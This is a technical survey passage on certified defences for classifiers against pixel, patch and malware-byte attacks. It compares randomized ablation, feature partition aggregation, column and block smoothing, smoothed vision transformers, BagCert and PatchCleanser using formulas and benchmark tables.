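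The difference arises because several of the attacker's changed pixels can appear in the same random copy, where together they can affect only one vote. With fixed groups, the attacker knows the grouping and can put each change in a different group, so each can affect a separate vote. The share of votes at risk is then ρ/T, compared with about 1 − (1 − 1/T)^ρ for random copies.

This hardly matters at the radii the methods reach. The table gives the smallest lead over the runner-up, as a share of all votes, that certifies each radius on CIFAR-10. It compares 115 groups of about nine pixels with random copies that show nine pixels each, and leaves out ties and sampling error.

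| Changed pixels | Lead needed, 115 fixed groups | Lead needed, random copies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| 13 | 22.6% | 21.8% |
| 25 | 43.5% | 40.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 72.8% |
| 57 | 99.1% | 80.8% |
| 75 | impossible | 99.4% |

At FPA's median of 13 pixels, the fixed groups need a lead that is less than one percentage point larger. Both medians are far below their ceilings of 57 and 75, so they depend mainly on how often the voters are right. Users who need a larger radius can raise the ceiling by choosing more groups. For 52 changed pixels, 115 groups certify 8.2% of the images and 500 groups certify 27.6%, while the best setting of randomized ablation that Hammoudeh and Lowd tried certifies 21.2%.

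The medians make the CIFAR-10 results look further apart than they are. At 13 pixels, FPA certifies 50.0% of the images with the run-off and 47.7% with an ordinary vote, while randomized ablation with k = 10 certifies 47.5%. The run-off takes FPA just past the halfway mark that defines the median. The run-off matters even more on MNIST, where FPA with an ordinary vote has a lower median than randomized ablation. The run-off doesn't require disjoint groups, since Δ limits the change in any share of the copies, including the share on which the classifier scores one label above another. Randomized ablation could probably use a run-off too, but Hammoudeh and Lowd did not test this.

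Regular spacing gives FPA another advantage on images. Hammoudeh and Lowd number the pixels row by row and assign them to the groups in turn, so that each model receives pixels spread across the whole image. Random selection sometimes wastes visible pixels by putting them side by side. With 25 groups on CIFAR-10, regular spacing raised certified accuracy at 8 pixels from 42.5% to 53.0%. With 115 groups, the gain at 10 pixels was smaller, from 49.6% to 51.2%. The number of groups matters, because if it divides the image width evenly, each model receives only vertical lines of pixels. Giving each model a solid block of pixels worked much worse than random groups, since many blocks missed the centre of the image.

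With an ordinary vote, the median for those 115 random groups on CIFAR-10 is below 10, so separate models and votes known with certainty were not enough to beat randomized ablation there. Similarly, in Levine and Feizi's 2022 results, their defence with arbitrary fixed groups, a shared network and an ordinary vote gave slightly worse certificates than randomized ablation.

Specialised models seem to matter much more for tables. An ablation model has to handle every combination of visible columns, whereas each FPA model always sees the same ones. The clearest evidence comes from Weather, where Hammoudeh and Lowd also ran FPA with linear models, the kind they used for randomized ablation. With about 12 columns visible to each voter, FPA was accurate on 79.6% of the inputs and randomized ablation on 57.7%. A linear model gives each column a fixed weight, so a shared model cannot adjust its weights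 to each combination, but a model trained for one group can give a column more weight to make up for the missing ones. Linear FPA reached a median of 3 on Weather and 2 on Ames, so decision trees account for only one column of the gain on each.

The effect of specialisation is harder to measure on images, because the networks differed too. On whole CIFAR-10 images, FPA's ResNet9 reached 95.4% accuracy, compared with 93.0% for randomized ablation's ResNet18. With about 100 visible pixels, FPA reached 86.1% and randomized ablation 80.1%. With about ten, the difference was only two points. Some of FPA's advantage probably comes from better spacing and a better network.

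Eliminating sampling error improves the certified radius only slightly. With 100,000 copies and 99.99% confidence, the bounds reduce the guaranteed lead by roughly 0.012 when the votes are well divided. At k = 10 on CIFAR-10, the lead must grow by nearly 0.02 to certify each further pixel. Sampling therefore reduces randomized ablation's certified radius by less than one pixel on a typical image.

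### Groups that overlap

Disjoint groups give each model very few positions. Letting the groups overlap would allow more models, or more positions per model, but one changed position could then affect several votes. With overlap, computing the exact radius means finding the smallest set of positions that affects enough models to change the result. This is a form of the partial set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

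A greedy search for the fewest positions an attacker must change can produce a false certificate. Suppose eleven models all vote for the winner, so an attacker needs to change six votes. Position A appears in models 1, 2 and 3, position B in models 4, 5 and 6, and position C in models 2, 3, 4 and 5. Every other position appears in only one model. The greedy search takes C first because it reaches the most models, and then needs two more positions to reach six. It would report that the winner can withstand two changes, even though changing A and B is enough to defeat it.

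Randomized ablation avoids this problem even though its copies overlap heavily, because any ρ changed positions reach the same number of copies.

For a limited number of overlapping groups, Hammoudeh and Lowd borrow a safe bound from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), which reuses each training example in several models. They divide the positions into small sets and give each set to φ models. Suppose that a of the φ models using a given set vote for the winner and b vote for some rival. If the attacker makes all φ vote for the rival, the winner's lead falls by φ + a − b. The sum of the r largest such losses is an upper bound on how far r changes can reduce the lead, and the calculation has to cover every rival. The bound may count the same model twice, so the certified radius can be too small but never too large. An integer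 linear program could find the exact answer, though it may take much longer.

Letting the groups overlap helped only modestly in the tests, all of which used an ordinary vote. On CIFAR-10, where each model received one twenty-fifth of the pixels, overlap raised certified accuracy at 8 pixels from 42.5% for random disjoint groups to 45.8%, but regularly spaced disjoint groups reached 53.0%. On MNIST, overlapping groups did slightly better than regularly spaced ones at small radii, with 87.6% against 86.5% at 4 pixels. The best CIFAR-10 result with overlap placed each pixel in 40 models, which required 1,000 networks instead of 25.

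## Removing the randomness for patches with blocks and bands

Overlapping views are much easier to certify when the attacker's pixels must lie side by side. In a patch attack, the attacker chooses one m × m square anywhere in the image and sets its pixels to any values. If each view is a block or a vertical band of pixels, every such square touches the same number of views, so a certificate needs only that number and the vote counts. Levine and Feizi introduced this defence in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*.

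### Why scattered pixels defend badly against patches

A patch is a sparse attack with ρ = m², so randomized ablation already covers it. But the same certificate also has to cover an attacker who spreads those m² pixels over the whole image, which makes it much weaker than a patch attack requires. Levine and Feizi illustrate this with an image of 8 × 8 pixels and a patch of 3 × 3. Four visible pixels chosen at random include at least one of the nine changed pixels with probability

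1 − C(55, 4) / C(64, 4) = 0.463.

If the four visible pixels form a 2 × 2 block, only 16 of the 64 possible blocks overlap the patch, so the probability of overlap is 0.25. Four pixels chosen at random are more likely to overlap the patch because each has an almost independent chance of landing on it, whereas the pixels in a block tend to hit or miss it together.

The difference is much larger at realistic sizes. These are the overlap probabilities for a 5 × 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image of 32 × 32 pixels:

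| View | Visible pixels | Chance of showing part of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 25 | 46.5% |
| Random pixels | 128 | 96.6% |
| Column 4 pixels wide | 128 | 25% |
| Block of 12 × 12 | 144 | 25% |

Randomized ablation can show only 11 pixels while keeping the chance of including part of the patch at or below 25%. Showing a block or a column instead allows more than ten times as many pixels at the same risk, although solid blocks did badly as feature groups against scattered changes.

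Column views certify nearly 58% of CIFAR-10 images against a 5 × 5 patch. Randomized ablation certified 36.4% in tests by Hammoudeh and Lowd, using the better of the two vote conditions.

### Counting the views that a patch can touch

Suppose each view shows a vertical band s pixels wide, which Levine and Feizi call a column. A column that starts at position x covers positions x to x + s − 1, and a patch m pixels wide with its left edge at position i covers i to i + m − 1. They overlap when x is between i − s + 1 and i + m − 1, so m + s − 1 columns overlap the patch. Columns that run past the right edge continue at the left edge, so an image of width w has w columns, and the number that overlap the patch is the same wherever the patch lies.

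A block of s × s pixels overlaps the patch only if the two overlap both horizontally and vertically. They overlap at m + s − 1 positions in each direction, so the patch overlaps (m + s − 1)² of the h × w blocks, where h is the height of the image.

Let N be the number of views that the patch touches. As with disjoint groups, each of these views can cut the winner's lead by two votes, so the lead falls by at most 2N. Write n for a label's vote count. The prediction c is safe if

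n(c) ≥ n(c′) + t + 2N for every other label c′,

where t is again 1 if c′ would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

For CIFAR-10 with columns 4 pixels wide and a 5 × 5 patch, N = 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. The winning class therefore needs a lead of at least 16 votes when 32 are cast, or 17 if it would lose a tie. A vote of 24 to 8 is just enough if the winner has the lower class number, because the worst attack produces a 16–16 tie. If the winner has 22 votes and two rivals have 5 each, the lead is 17 and the label is safe regardless of how ties are broken.

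A wider column shows the network more but raises the required lead. Levine and Feizi measured both effects on 5,000 validation images:

| Column width | Columns touched by a 5 × 5 patch | Lead needed, up to ties | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 72.58% | 50.94% |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 84.04% | 58.08% |
| 8 | 12 | 24 | 90.68% | 52.90% |
| 11 | 15 | 30 | 92.26% | 45.12% |

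At a width of 11, an image is certified only if the vote is almost unanimous, yet 45% of the images are certified. Clean accuracy at that width is close to the 93.0% that the same kind of network reaches on whole images, so the width suits a user who cares mainly about clean accuracy but still wants some certificates. The width that worked best for 5 × 5 patches also worked best for other patch sizes, so one trained network can be used for several sizes. With columns 4 pixels wide, the largest patch that any vote could certify is 13 × 13.

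Columns did slightly better than blocks on CIFAR-10. The best block size, 12 × 12, certified 56.08% of the validation images and had the same 25% overlap probability as the best column. The gap was wider on MNIST, where columns certified 53.22% and blocks 44.04%. A column crosses the full height of a digit, so it usually shows some of the strokes even though it contains fewer pixels than a block. Horizontal bands, or rows, certified 45.32% on MNIST.

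Levine and Feizi also tried views made of several pieces. They divided each MNIST image into a grid of 49 squares of 4 × 4 pixels and showed two squares at a time, which gives 1,176 views. A 5 × 5 patch touches at most four squares, so it appears in at most 186 views (15.8%). This method certified 43.40% of the digits, almost as many as the best single block. Showing two separate columns was much worse than showing one.

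### What exact counting adds

A CIFAR-10 image has only 32 column views, so the classifier can label them all. A certificate then takes 32 forward passes and about 6 milliseconds, compared with at least 10,000 passes for randomized ablation. Block views take 1,024 passes and about 170 milliseconds. Column and block certificates both have no failure probability.

Levine and Feizi separated the effects of exact counting from those of another change, which lets the base classifier name no label or several. They compared three versions of column smoothing against 5 × 5 patches, each at its best width:

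| Data | Exact count, any number of labels per column | Exact count, one label per column | Random sample of columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 53.22% | 22.20% | 16.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.08% | 57.36% | 50.38% |

Exact counting alone adds about six points on MNIST and seven on CIFAR-10. The gain must come mostly from the vote condition, because the sampled version required a majority and the exact version compares the winner with the actual runner-up. Levine and Feizi credit the removal of estimation error, but this can explain very little of the gain. On CIFAR-10, the sampled version drew 11,000 copies from 32 possible columns, and its lower bound was less than 0.01 below the observed vote share. The true share can only be a multiple of 1/32, or about 0.031, so an error that small rarely changes the outcome.

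Letting the network abstain helps far more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Columns near the edge of a digit are often completely black, whatever the digit. A network that must choose a label gives all of these columns the same one, and those votes count against every other digit. In Levine and Feizi's version, the network votes for every label whose score on a column reaches a threshold, usually 0.3. The scores add up to 1, so a column produces at most three votes, and a black column can produce none. The theorem still holds because changing a column can still take at most one vote from the winner and give at most one to each rival. Photographs have few blank columns, so the threshold adds less than a point on CIFAR-10.

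When each block had to receive exactly one label, with no option to abstain, clean and certified accuracy on MNIST were both 10.80% for blocks of up to 3 × 3 pixels. The classifier was evidently returning the same label for every image, like the useless classifier that Cullen and colleagues describe.

### The results in 2020

The method's baseline on the test sets was the only earlier certified patch defence, by Chiang and colleagues. Their defence uses interval bound propagation, which computes the range of values each layer of a network can take across all possible patch contents.

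| Data and patch | Column smoothing, certified (clean) | Interval bounds, certified (clean) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 5 | 52.44% (96.54%) | 60.4% (92.0%) |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 5 | 57.58% (83.82%) | 30.3% (47.8%) |
| ImageNet, 42 × 42 | 13.9% (44.6%) | not feasible |

Interval bounds were better on MNIST but much worse on colour photographs, and Chiang and colleagues did not expect them to scale to ImageNet. The ImageNet patch covers about 2% of an image 299 pixels wide. The LaVAN attack had used patches of that size to reduce an undefended network's accuracy to zero.

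Column smoothing's certified accuracy of 13.9% is low, but a new attack by Chiang and colleagues cut the accuracy of the best empirical defence of the time from 71% to 14%. Later attacks could lower that 14% further, whereas the certified 13.9% is a guaranteed minimum. However, column smoothing's clean accuracy was only 44.6%.

### Transformers that skip the hidden pixels

The weak point on ImageNet was the base classifier. Levine and Feizi used ResNets, convolutional networks that combine each pixel first with its near neighbours and only gradually with more distant ones. They also use as much computation on hidden pixels as on visible ones. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) replaced the ResNets with vision transformers, which cut the image into small squares, turn each into a list of numbers called a token, and combine information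 from all the tokens at every layer.

Each token encodes its position, so the visible tokens keep their locations even when the hidden ones are removed. Salman and colleagues therefore drop every token whose square is completely hidden. With the usual squares of 16 × 16 pixels, an image 224 pixels wide has 14 columns of tokens, and a view 19 pixels wide overlaps only two or three of them. Dropping the others saves most of the computation and barely changes the accuracy.

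These are the ImageNet results. The time is for 1,024 images, and the stride is the distance between the starting positions of neighbouring columns:

| Base classifier | Column width, stride | Clean accuracy | Certified, patch of 1% | Certified, patch of 2% | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19, 1 | 51.5% | 22.8% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-S, small transformer | 19, 1 | 63.5% | 36.8% | 31.6% | 14.0 |
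| ViT-B, larger transformer | 19, 1 | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 31.5 |
| ViT-B | 37, 1 | 73.2% | 43.0% | 38.2% | 58.7 |
| ViT-B | 19, 10 | 68.3% | 36.9% | 36.9% | 3.2 |
| ViT-B | 37, 10 | 72.6% | 41.3% | 36.1% | 5.9 |

An undefended ResNet-50 takes 0.67 seconds and reaches 76.1%, so the fastest defended ViT-B is about five times slower and eight points less accurate. An undefended ViT-B reaches 81.8%, which is a fairer baseline for measuring the accuracy lost to the defence. The best earlier certified accuracy for a 2% patch was PatchGuard's 26.0%, but that model was built for one patch size and could not certify predictions against larger patches.

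ViT-S is about the same size as ResNet-50 and certifies 13 points more against a 2% patch, but this overstates the transformer's advantage because ResNet-50 does better when trained with wider columns. At a width of 37, its certified accuracy rises from 18% to 27%, about 6 points behind ViT-S. Salman and colleagues also stopped training early because ResNets otherwise overfitted badly to the ablated images, which probably helps explain why their ResNet-50 beat the original method's 14.0%. They filled hidden pixels with zeros instead of a NULL value and still reproduced Levine and Feizi's results, which agrees with the earlier evidence that the encoding matters little.

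The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller. Against a 4 × 4 patch, certified accuracy was 59.0% for ResNet-50, 63.8% for ViT-S and 67.6% for ViT-B, which had a clean accuracy of 90.8%. All of these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, unlike those of Levine and Feizi, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the architecture.

Using every tenth column makes the vote about ten times faster and changes how many columns a patch can touch. If columns of width b start every s pixels, a patch m pixels wide touches at most ⌈(m + b − 1)/s⌉ of them, where the brackets mean rounding up. Salman and colleagues print this formula with s in place of b, apparently by mistake, since their results fit the version given here. With b = 19 and s = 10, a patch 23 pixels wide (1% of the image) and one 32 pixels wide (2%) each touch up to five columns, so the table has the same certified accuracy for both.

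The formula also requires evenly spaced columns, but 224 is not a multiple of 10. If the view that starts at 220 wraps round to the left edge, a patch over pixel columns 14 to 45, counting from 0, touches six views, one more than the formula allows. A certificate based on five would then be invalid for some images. A stride that divides the width exactly, such as 8, avoids the problem.

Even with these savings, blocks remained worse than columns on ImageNet, where a full set of blocks has 50,176 views. After a search over block sizes and strides, their best certified accuracy with ViT-B was up to five points below that of columns.

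### Windows of bytes in malware detection

The same count works in one dimension. A malware detector reads a program file as a sequence of bytes and labels it malicious or harmless. An attacker can try to disguise a malicious program by rewriting a stretch of bytes that the program doesn't use. DRSM (de-randomized smoothing on malware classifier) cuts the file into windows, labels each one separately and takes a vote. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses a similar scheme that splits a file of L bytes into ⌈L/z⌉ non-overlapping chunks of z bytes.

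A run of p changed bytes touches at most ⌈(p − 1)/z⌉ + 1 chunks of z bytes. If an attacker can rewrite 60,000 consecutive bytes of a 1,000,000-byte file split into 20 chunks of 50,000 bytes, the attack touches at most three chunks and can reduce the lead by at most six votes. If 14 chunks vote "malicious" and 6 vote "harmless", the worst result is 11 to 9, and the detector still raises the alarm. At 13 to 7, the worst result is a tie, so the guarantee depends on whether the detector treats ties as malicious.

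Voting probably suits malware worse than photographs. Most parts of a photograph of a dog contain some evidence of the dog, but a malicious program may keep its harmful code in one small section and fill the rest with ordinary code. A detector could then correctly label most chunks of the program as harmless, and the vote would wrongly classify the whole program as harmless. Larger chunks reduce this risk but leave fewer votes.

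An attacker can also lengthen a program file, which isn't possible with an image of fixed size. The 2024 paper gives certificates for attacks that pad the end of the file or insert new bytes into it. Padding leaves earlier chunks unchanged, though it may alter the last one if that was only partly full. Each extra chunk can add one vote for the wrong label, which reduces the winner's lead by one, whereas an altered chunk can reduce it by two. Bytes inserted in the middle are harder to handle because they shift everything after them relative to the chunk boundaries. *RS-Del* (2023) instead deletes bytes at random, which gives certificates for insertions, deletions and substitutions.

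### A tighter count for each patch position

The requirement of a 2N lead assumes that every view touched by the patch was voting for the winner, which is often untrue. In *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Metzen and Yatsura (2021) check each possible patch position separately. For each position, they keep the votes of the views that the patch cannot touch and assume that the other N all go to the rival. The label is safe if it still leads at every position.

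Suppose a CIFAR-10 label leads the runner-up by 14 votes out of 32, with N = 8. The general condition fails, because 14 is less than 2N = 16. But suppose any eight neighbouring columns contain at most six votes for the winner and at least one for the runner-up. A patch can then take at most six votes from the winner and add at most seven to the runner-up, so the lead shrinks by at most 13 and the winner stays ahead. The check takes hardly any extra time and requires no retraining. Against patches covering about 2% of the image, it raised the same models' certified accuracy by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and from 18.9% to 22.9% on ImageNet.

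Metzen and Yatsura's own defence, BagCert, works like block smoothing but computes all the votes in a single pass. Each output of its convolutional network depends on only a small square of the input, 7 × 7 pixels in their best CIFAR-10 model, and the outputs form a 32 × 32 grid of local votes. A final step turns every score into 0 or 1, so a patch cannot give one vote an enormous weight. Metzen and Yatsura also train the network directly to increase the lead that the certificate needs.

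BagCert certified 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in 43 seconds, compared with 788 seconds for block smoothing and 28 for column smoothing. Its clean accuracy was 86% and its certified accuracy against 5 × 5 patches was 60%, both slightly higher than column smoothing's.

### Wide, tall and square patches

The results so far are for square patches, and column certificates depend heavily on that shape. A column runs the full height of the image, so the number of columns a patch touches depends on its width, not its height. A certificate for a 5 × 5 patch therefore also covers a stripe 5 pixels wide and 32 high, or 160 pixels, but a wide, short patch with far fewer pixels can defeat it.

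Metzen and Yatsura tested this with all the rectangles of 24 pixels. The counts below are for columns 4 pixels wide and for BagCert with squares of 7 × 7:

| Patch, width × height | Columns touched, of 32 | Lead needed, up to ties | BagCert votes touched, of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 1 | 27 | impossible | 210 |
| 12 × 2 | 15 | 30 | 144 |
| 8 × 3 | 11 | 22 | 126 |
| 6 × 4 | 9 | 18 | 120 |
| 4 × 6 | 7 | 14 | 120 |
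| 3 × 8 | 6 | 12 | 126 |
| 2 × 12 | 5 | 10 | 144 |
| 1 × 24 | 4 | 8 | 210 |

Hammoudeh and Lowd compare the lowest and highest certified accuracy over these eight shapes on CIFAR-10, and add FPA with 180 groups of pixels:

| Defence | Lowest, 24-pixel rectangles | Highest, 24-pixel rectangles | 5 × 5 square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column smoothing | 0% | 72.7% | 57.7% |
| BagCert | 43.1% | 60.2% | 60.0% |
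| FPA with run-off | 41.6% | 41.6% | 41.0% |
| Randomized ablation, margin condition | 37.3% | 37.3% | 36.4% |

The results of FPA and randomized ablation depend only on how many pixels are changed, so they are the same for every shape. BagCert assumes that the changed pixels form a rectangle and is better than FPA for all eight shapes, but in its worst case, patches one pixel high or wide, this assumption gains it only 1.5 points.

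Metzen and Yatsura conclude that column smoothing is not a general patch defence, because an attacker does not have to use a square patch. This is true if the attacker can choose the shape freely. The certificate is still useful when something else limits the patch's width, since a certificate for width m covers a patch of any shape that fits within m columns. For example, a round sticker 5 pixels across is no harder to certify than a square one of the same width.

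Combining the row and column views into a single vote of 64 would only partly solve the problem. With bands 4 pixels wide, a 12 × 2 patch would touch 20 of the 64 views, which leaves a reasonable margin. A 24 × 1 patch would still touch 31, so the winning class would need a lead of 62 votes.

### Several patches at once

Two patches in different parts of the image can touch twice as many columns as one. For two 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10 and columns 4 pixels wide, N is 16 and the required lead is 32, so the vote must be unanimous and the winning class must also win ties. Columns one pixel wide would reduce the required lead to 20, but clean accuracy at that width is under 73%. FPA treats the two patches as 50 changed pixels, and its 500-group version can still certify over a quarter of the images against that many, so defences that make no assumption about shape have an advantage against multiple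 patches.

Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025), in *Filtered-ViT*, tested up to four patches on ImageNet, each covering 1% of the image. They generated the patches with LaVAN and placed them in the corners. The robust accuracy of the smoothed vision transformer fell from 43.8% with one patch to 31.2% with four. The robust accuracy of their own system, which first applies a filter meant to smooth away suspicious regions, fell from 53.2% to 46.3%.

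Neither four-patch figure is a certificate against four patches. With columns 19 pixels wide, a 1% patch touches up to 41 of the 224 columns. Three patches spaced apart can touch 123, and certifying an image would then require a lead of 246 votes, which is impossible with only 224. Patches in the four corners touch only 64 columns, because the two on each side share the same columns and, since columns wrap round the edge, all four form one band 46 pixels wide.

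The filter is also a problem because it computes each pixel from a neighbourhood of up to 7 × 7, so a patch can alter pixels up to three positions beyond its edge before the ablation begins. The filter's weights can also depend on an attention map, through which a patch might influence distant parts of the image. A valid certificate would have to count every view that these changes can affect, and Khanal and colleagues do not prove that theirs does. Their results are best read as evidence about one attack with patches in known positions.

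### Attacks that are not patches

Column smoothing certifies against far fewer changed pixels when they are scattered than when they form a patch. Each pixel appears in four columns of width 4, so two distant pixels touch eight columns, as many as a whole 5 × 5 patch. An image that is only just certified against that patch, or against the 160-pixel stripe, is therefore certified against only two pixels in arbitrary positions. Eight pixels spaced four apart in a row touch all 32 columns. Block smoothing does even worse with its best block size, 12 × 12. Each pixel appears in 144 of the 1,024 block positions, so a certificate for 256 touched views covers only one arbitrary pixel.

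Faint changes to the whole image affect every view, and no certificate applies to them. Levine and Feizi were concerned that column smoothing might be unusually vulnerable to such attacks, since one attack can target all the votes at once. They tested an l∞ attack on 500 CIFAR-10 images and found the defended classifier less accurate under attack than an undefended network, but not dramatically. The attack used a smooth approximation of the vote, because the real vote count has no useful gradient. The difference might be larger under a stronger attack.

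### Images that may already carry a patch

A deployed classifier may receive images that have already been attacked. A certificate for such an image can still be informative, because the patch relation is symmetric. If x′ is x with a patch, then x is also x′ with different pixels in the same region. A certificate at x′ guarantees that no change to one patch can alter the label, and restoring the original pixels is one such change. The classifier must therefore give x′ the same label as the clean image x. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, credit this argument to Yatsura and colleagues. It implies that an attacker can plant a certified label only by exceeding the assumed patch size.

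An attacker can remove the certificate more easily than change the label. A worst-case patch reduces the lead by 2N, and the attacked image still needs a lead of 2N to be certified, so the clean image needs a lead of at least 4N. For 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10 and columns 4 pixels wide, 4N is 32, so the lead must be all 32 votes.

Column and block smoothing can provide this kind of certificate, but they lower clean accuracy. Zhou and colleagues prove that existing mask-based defences, such as PatchCleanser, cannot provide it for any image whose raw label the patch has changed. Their own mask-based method can provide it, and reaches a certified accuracy of 35.1% on ImageNet images attacked with patches 16 pixels wide.

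## Covering masks and consistent predictions

Column smoothing shows the classifier a narrow band of the image, so a patch appears in only a few of the copies. A defence can also do the reverse, hiding a small region and showing everything else. If the masks are large enough and close enough together, at least one hides the whole patch, and that copy contains nothing the attacker wrote. Each copy shows most of the image, which makes its label more reliable. But nearly all the other copies show some of the patch, so a majority vote could easily go the attacker's way. Instead of taking a vote, *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) tests whether labels stay the same when a second mask is added.

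### How many masks it takes

A covering mask set is a set of masks such that any allowed patch lies wholly inside at least one of them. In one dimension, suppose masks m pixels wide start every s pixels. A patch p pixels wide starts at most s − 1 pixels after the left edge of some mask, so it always fits inside that mask if

m ≥ p + s − 1.

An image n pixels wide then needs ⌈(n − m)/s⌉ + 1 masks, with the last mask moved back, if necessary, to end at the edge of the image. For a row of six pixels and a patch two pixels wide, five masks of width 2 or three masks of width 3 are enough.

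The same calculation applies separately to the height and width of a photograph. Xiang and colleagues normally use six mask positions in each direction, which makes 36 masks. For a 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph (2% of the image), the masks are 64 × 64 and start every 33 pixels. Each hides about 8% of the image. Masks the same size as the patch would hide less, but covering every patch position would take 37,249 of them.

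Most 32 × 32 patches fit inside exactly one of the 36 masks, so the attacker may be able to change the labels of the other 35 copies.

### Two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser labels an image as follows:

1. Apply each mask separately and label the resulting copies. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label. For each mask that gave a different label, add every mask in the set as a second mask. If none of these additions changes the label, return it.
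3. If no label passes step 2, return the most common label from step 1.

Suppose a patch on a photograph of a dog makes the classifier label most of the masked copies "cat". One copy's mask hides the patch, and the classifier labels that copy "dog". Another copy's mask hides half of the patch, and the label is "fox". Adding a second mask to the "dog" copy never changes its label. One of the second masks on the "fox" copy hides the patch and changes the label to "dog", so PatchCleanser rejects "fox" and returns "dog".

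The certificate requires the base classifier to give the true label y to every copy of the clean image with two masks, including copies that use the same mask twice. To see why this is enough, let M be a mask that hides the patch. With M applied, the attacked and clean images are identical, and they stay identical if a second mask is added. The classifier therefore gives the label y to every copy of the attacked image that includes M, with or without a second mask.

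If step 1 returns a label, all the copies have the same label as the copy under M, so the label is y. Step 2 cannot return a wrong label, because M is among the second masks and adding it changes the label to y. Step 3 cannot return a wrong label either, because if the most common label were wrong, M would be one of the dissenting masks and step 2 would already have returned y. The defended classifier therefore returns y for every allowed patch.

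The proof requires only these labels from the base classifier and involves no sampling. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the proof to classifiers that assign several labels to one image.

### Accuracy compared with voting

The table compares PatchCleanser on ImageNet with the smoothed transformer of Salman and colleagues, using their ViT-B model and columns 37 pixels wide:

| Square patch | PatchCleanser, clean | PatchCleanser, certified | Smoothed transformer, clean | Smoothed transformer, certified |
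|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the image | 84.1% | 66.4% | 73.2% | 43.0% |
| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% | 73.2% | 38.2% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% | 73.2% | 34.1% |

PatchCleanser's transformer reaches 84.8% without a defence, so the defence lowers clean accuracy by about one point. A single wrong label among all the two-mask copies invalidates the certificate, whereas a vote can tolerate some errors. But the copies are much easier to label, because two 64 × 64 masks leave at least 83% of the image visible, compared with 17% for a column 37 pixels wide.

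PatchCleanser's transformer was also pretrained on extra images, but this explains little of the gap. In *PatchCURE*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) repeated the test without those images and still obtained 82.5% clean and 61.1% certified accuracy for a 2% patch.

### The cost of the second round

With n masks, there are n(n + 1)/2 different copies of an image that use one or two of them, or 666 for 36 masks. Certifying an image requires checking them all. Labelling an ordinary image usually takes far fewer, because the copies tend to agree in the first round. PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per clean ImageNet photograph, about 40 times as long as the undefended transformer. Attacked images take longer, since each mask that produces a label different from the majority requires up to 35 more copies. An attacker who cannot change the final label could still slow the system down by making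 the first-round labels disagree as much as possible.

Using fewer masks saves time, but each mask must hide more of the image. With four masks of 128 × 128 pixels, the time fell to 79 milliseconds, and certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%. Two of those masks together can hide 63% of the image.

Xiang and colleagues also describe challenger masking, a second round that takes less computation and gives the same certificate. It picks one mask as the current candidate and compares it with a challenger that gave a different label. The classifier then labels the image with both masks applied. If the result matches the challenger's label, the challenger replaces the candidate; otherwise, the challenger is discarded. This continues until only one label is left.

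On a certified image, the mask that hides the patch is never eliminated, because every copy that includes it gets the true label. Each comparison eliminates one mask, so 36 masks need at most 71 forward passes. Clean accuracy is slightly lower than with PatchCleanser's usual second round, because a wrong label has to pass fewer checks. Xiang and colleagues therefore kept the quadratic version as their main method.

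PatchCURE saves time by running the early layers of the network only once. It restricts those layers so that each of their outputs, called a feature, depends on a limited region of the image. If the regions are r pixels wide and start every s pixels, a patch p pixels wide can alter at most ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉ features in each direction. The masks then hide features instead of pixels, and only the later layers run again for each masked copy. The two-mask proof still holds, with altered features in place of altered pixels.

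These are results against a 2% patch on ImageNet, with speeds measured on clean images and the same graphics card:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ViT-B) | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| Vote: smoothed transformer, most robust setting | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 |
| Vote: smoothed transformer, fastest setting | 67.3% | 33.0% | 20.5 |
| Vote: ECViT, another smoothed transformer | 78.6% | 41.7% | 2.3 |
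| Masks: PatchCleanser, most robust setting | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| Masks: PatchCleanser, fastest setting | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| Masks: PatchCURE, masks after layer 9 of 12 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| Masks: PatchCURE, masks after layer 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |

PatchCURE's last version is almost as fast as the undefended network and still certifies more images than any voting method in the table. Unlike PatchCleanser, however, it is not compatible with existing classifiers, because it changes the network's early layers and requires retraining.

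### Choosing a patch size

Voting and masking both need a limit on the patch size. Column smoothing uses it only to compute the certificate, but PatchCleanser needs it earlier, to choose its masks. If the real patch is larger than this limit, there may be no mask that hides all of it, and the guarantee no longer applies.

A defender who is unsure of the patch size can overestimate it, because masks designed for a 64 × 64 patch also cover every 32 × 32 patch. PatchCleanser certifies 46.1% of ImageNet images with these masks. If the patch is really 32 × 32, overestimating its area fourfold lowers the certified share by about 16 points, but the result is still above the smoothed transformer's 38.2% for that size. For patches of 112 × 112, a quarter of the image, PatchCleanser certifies 20.5%.

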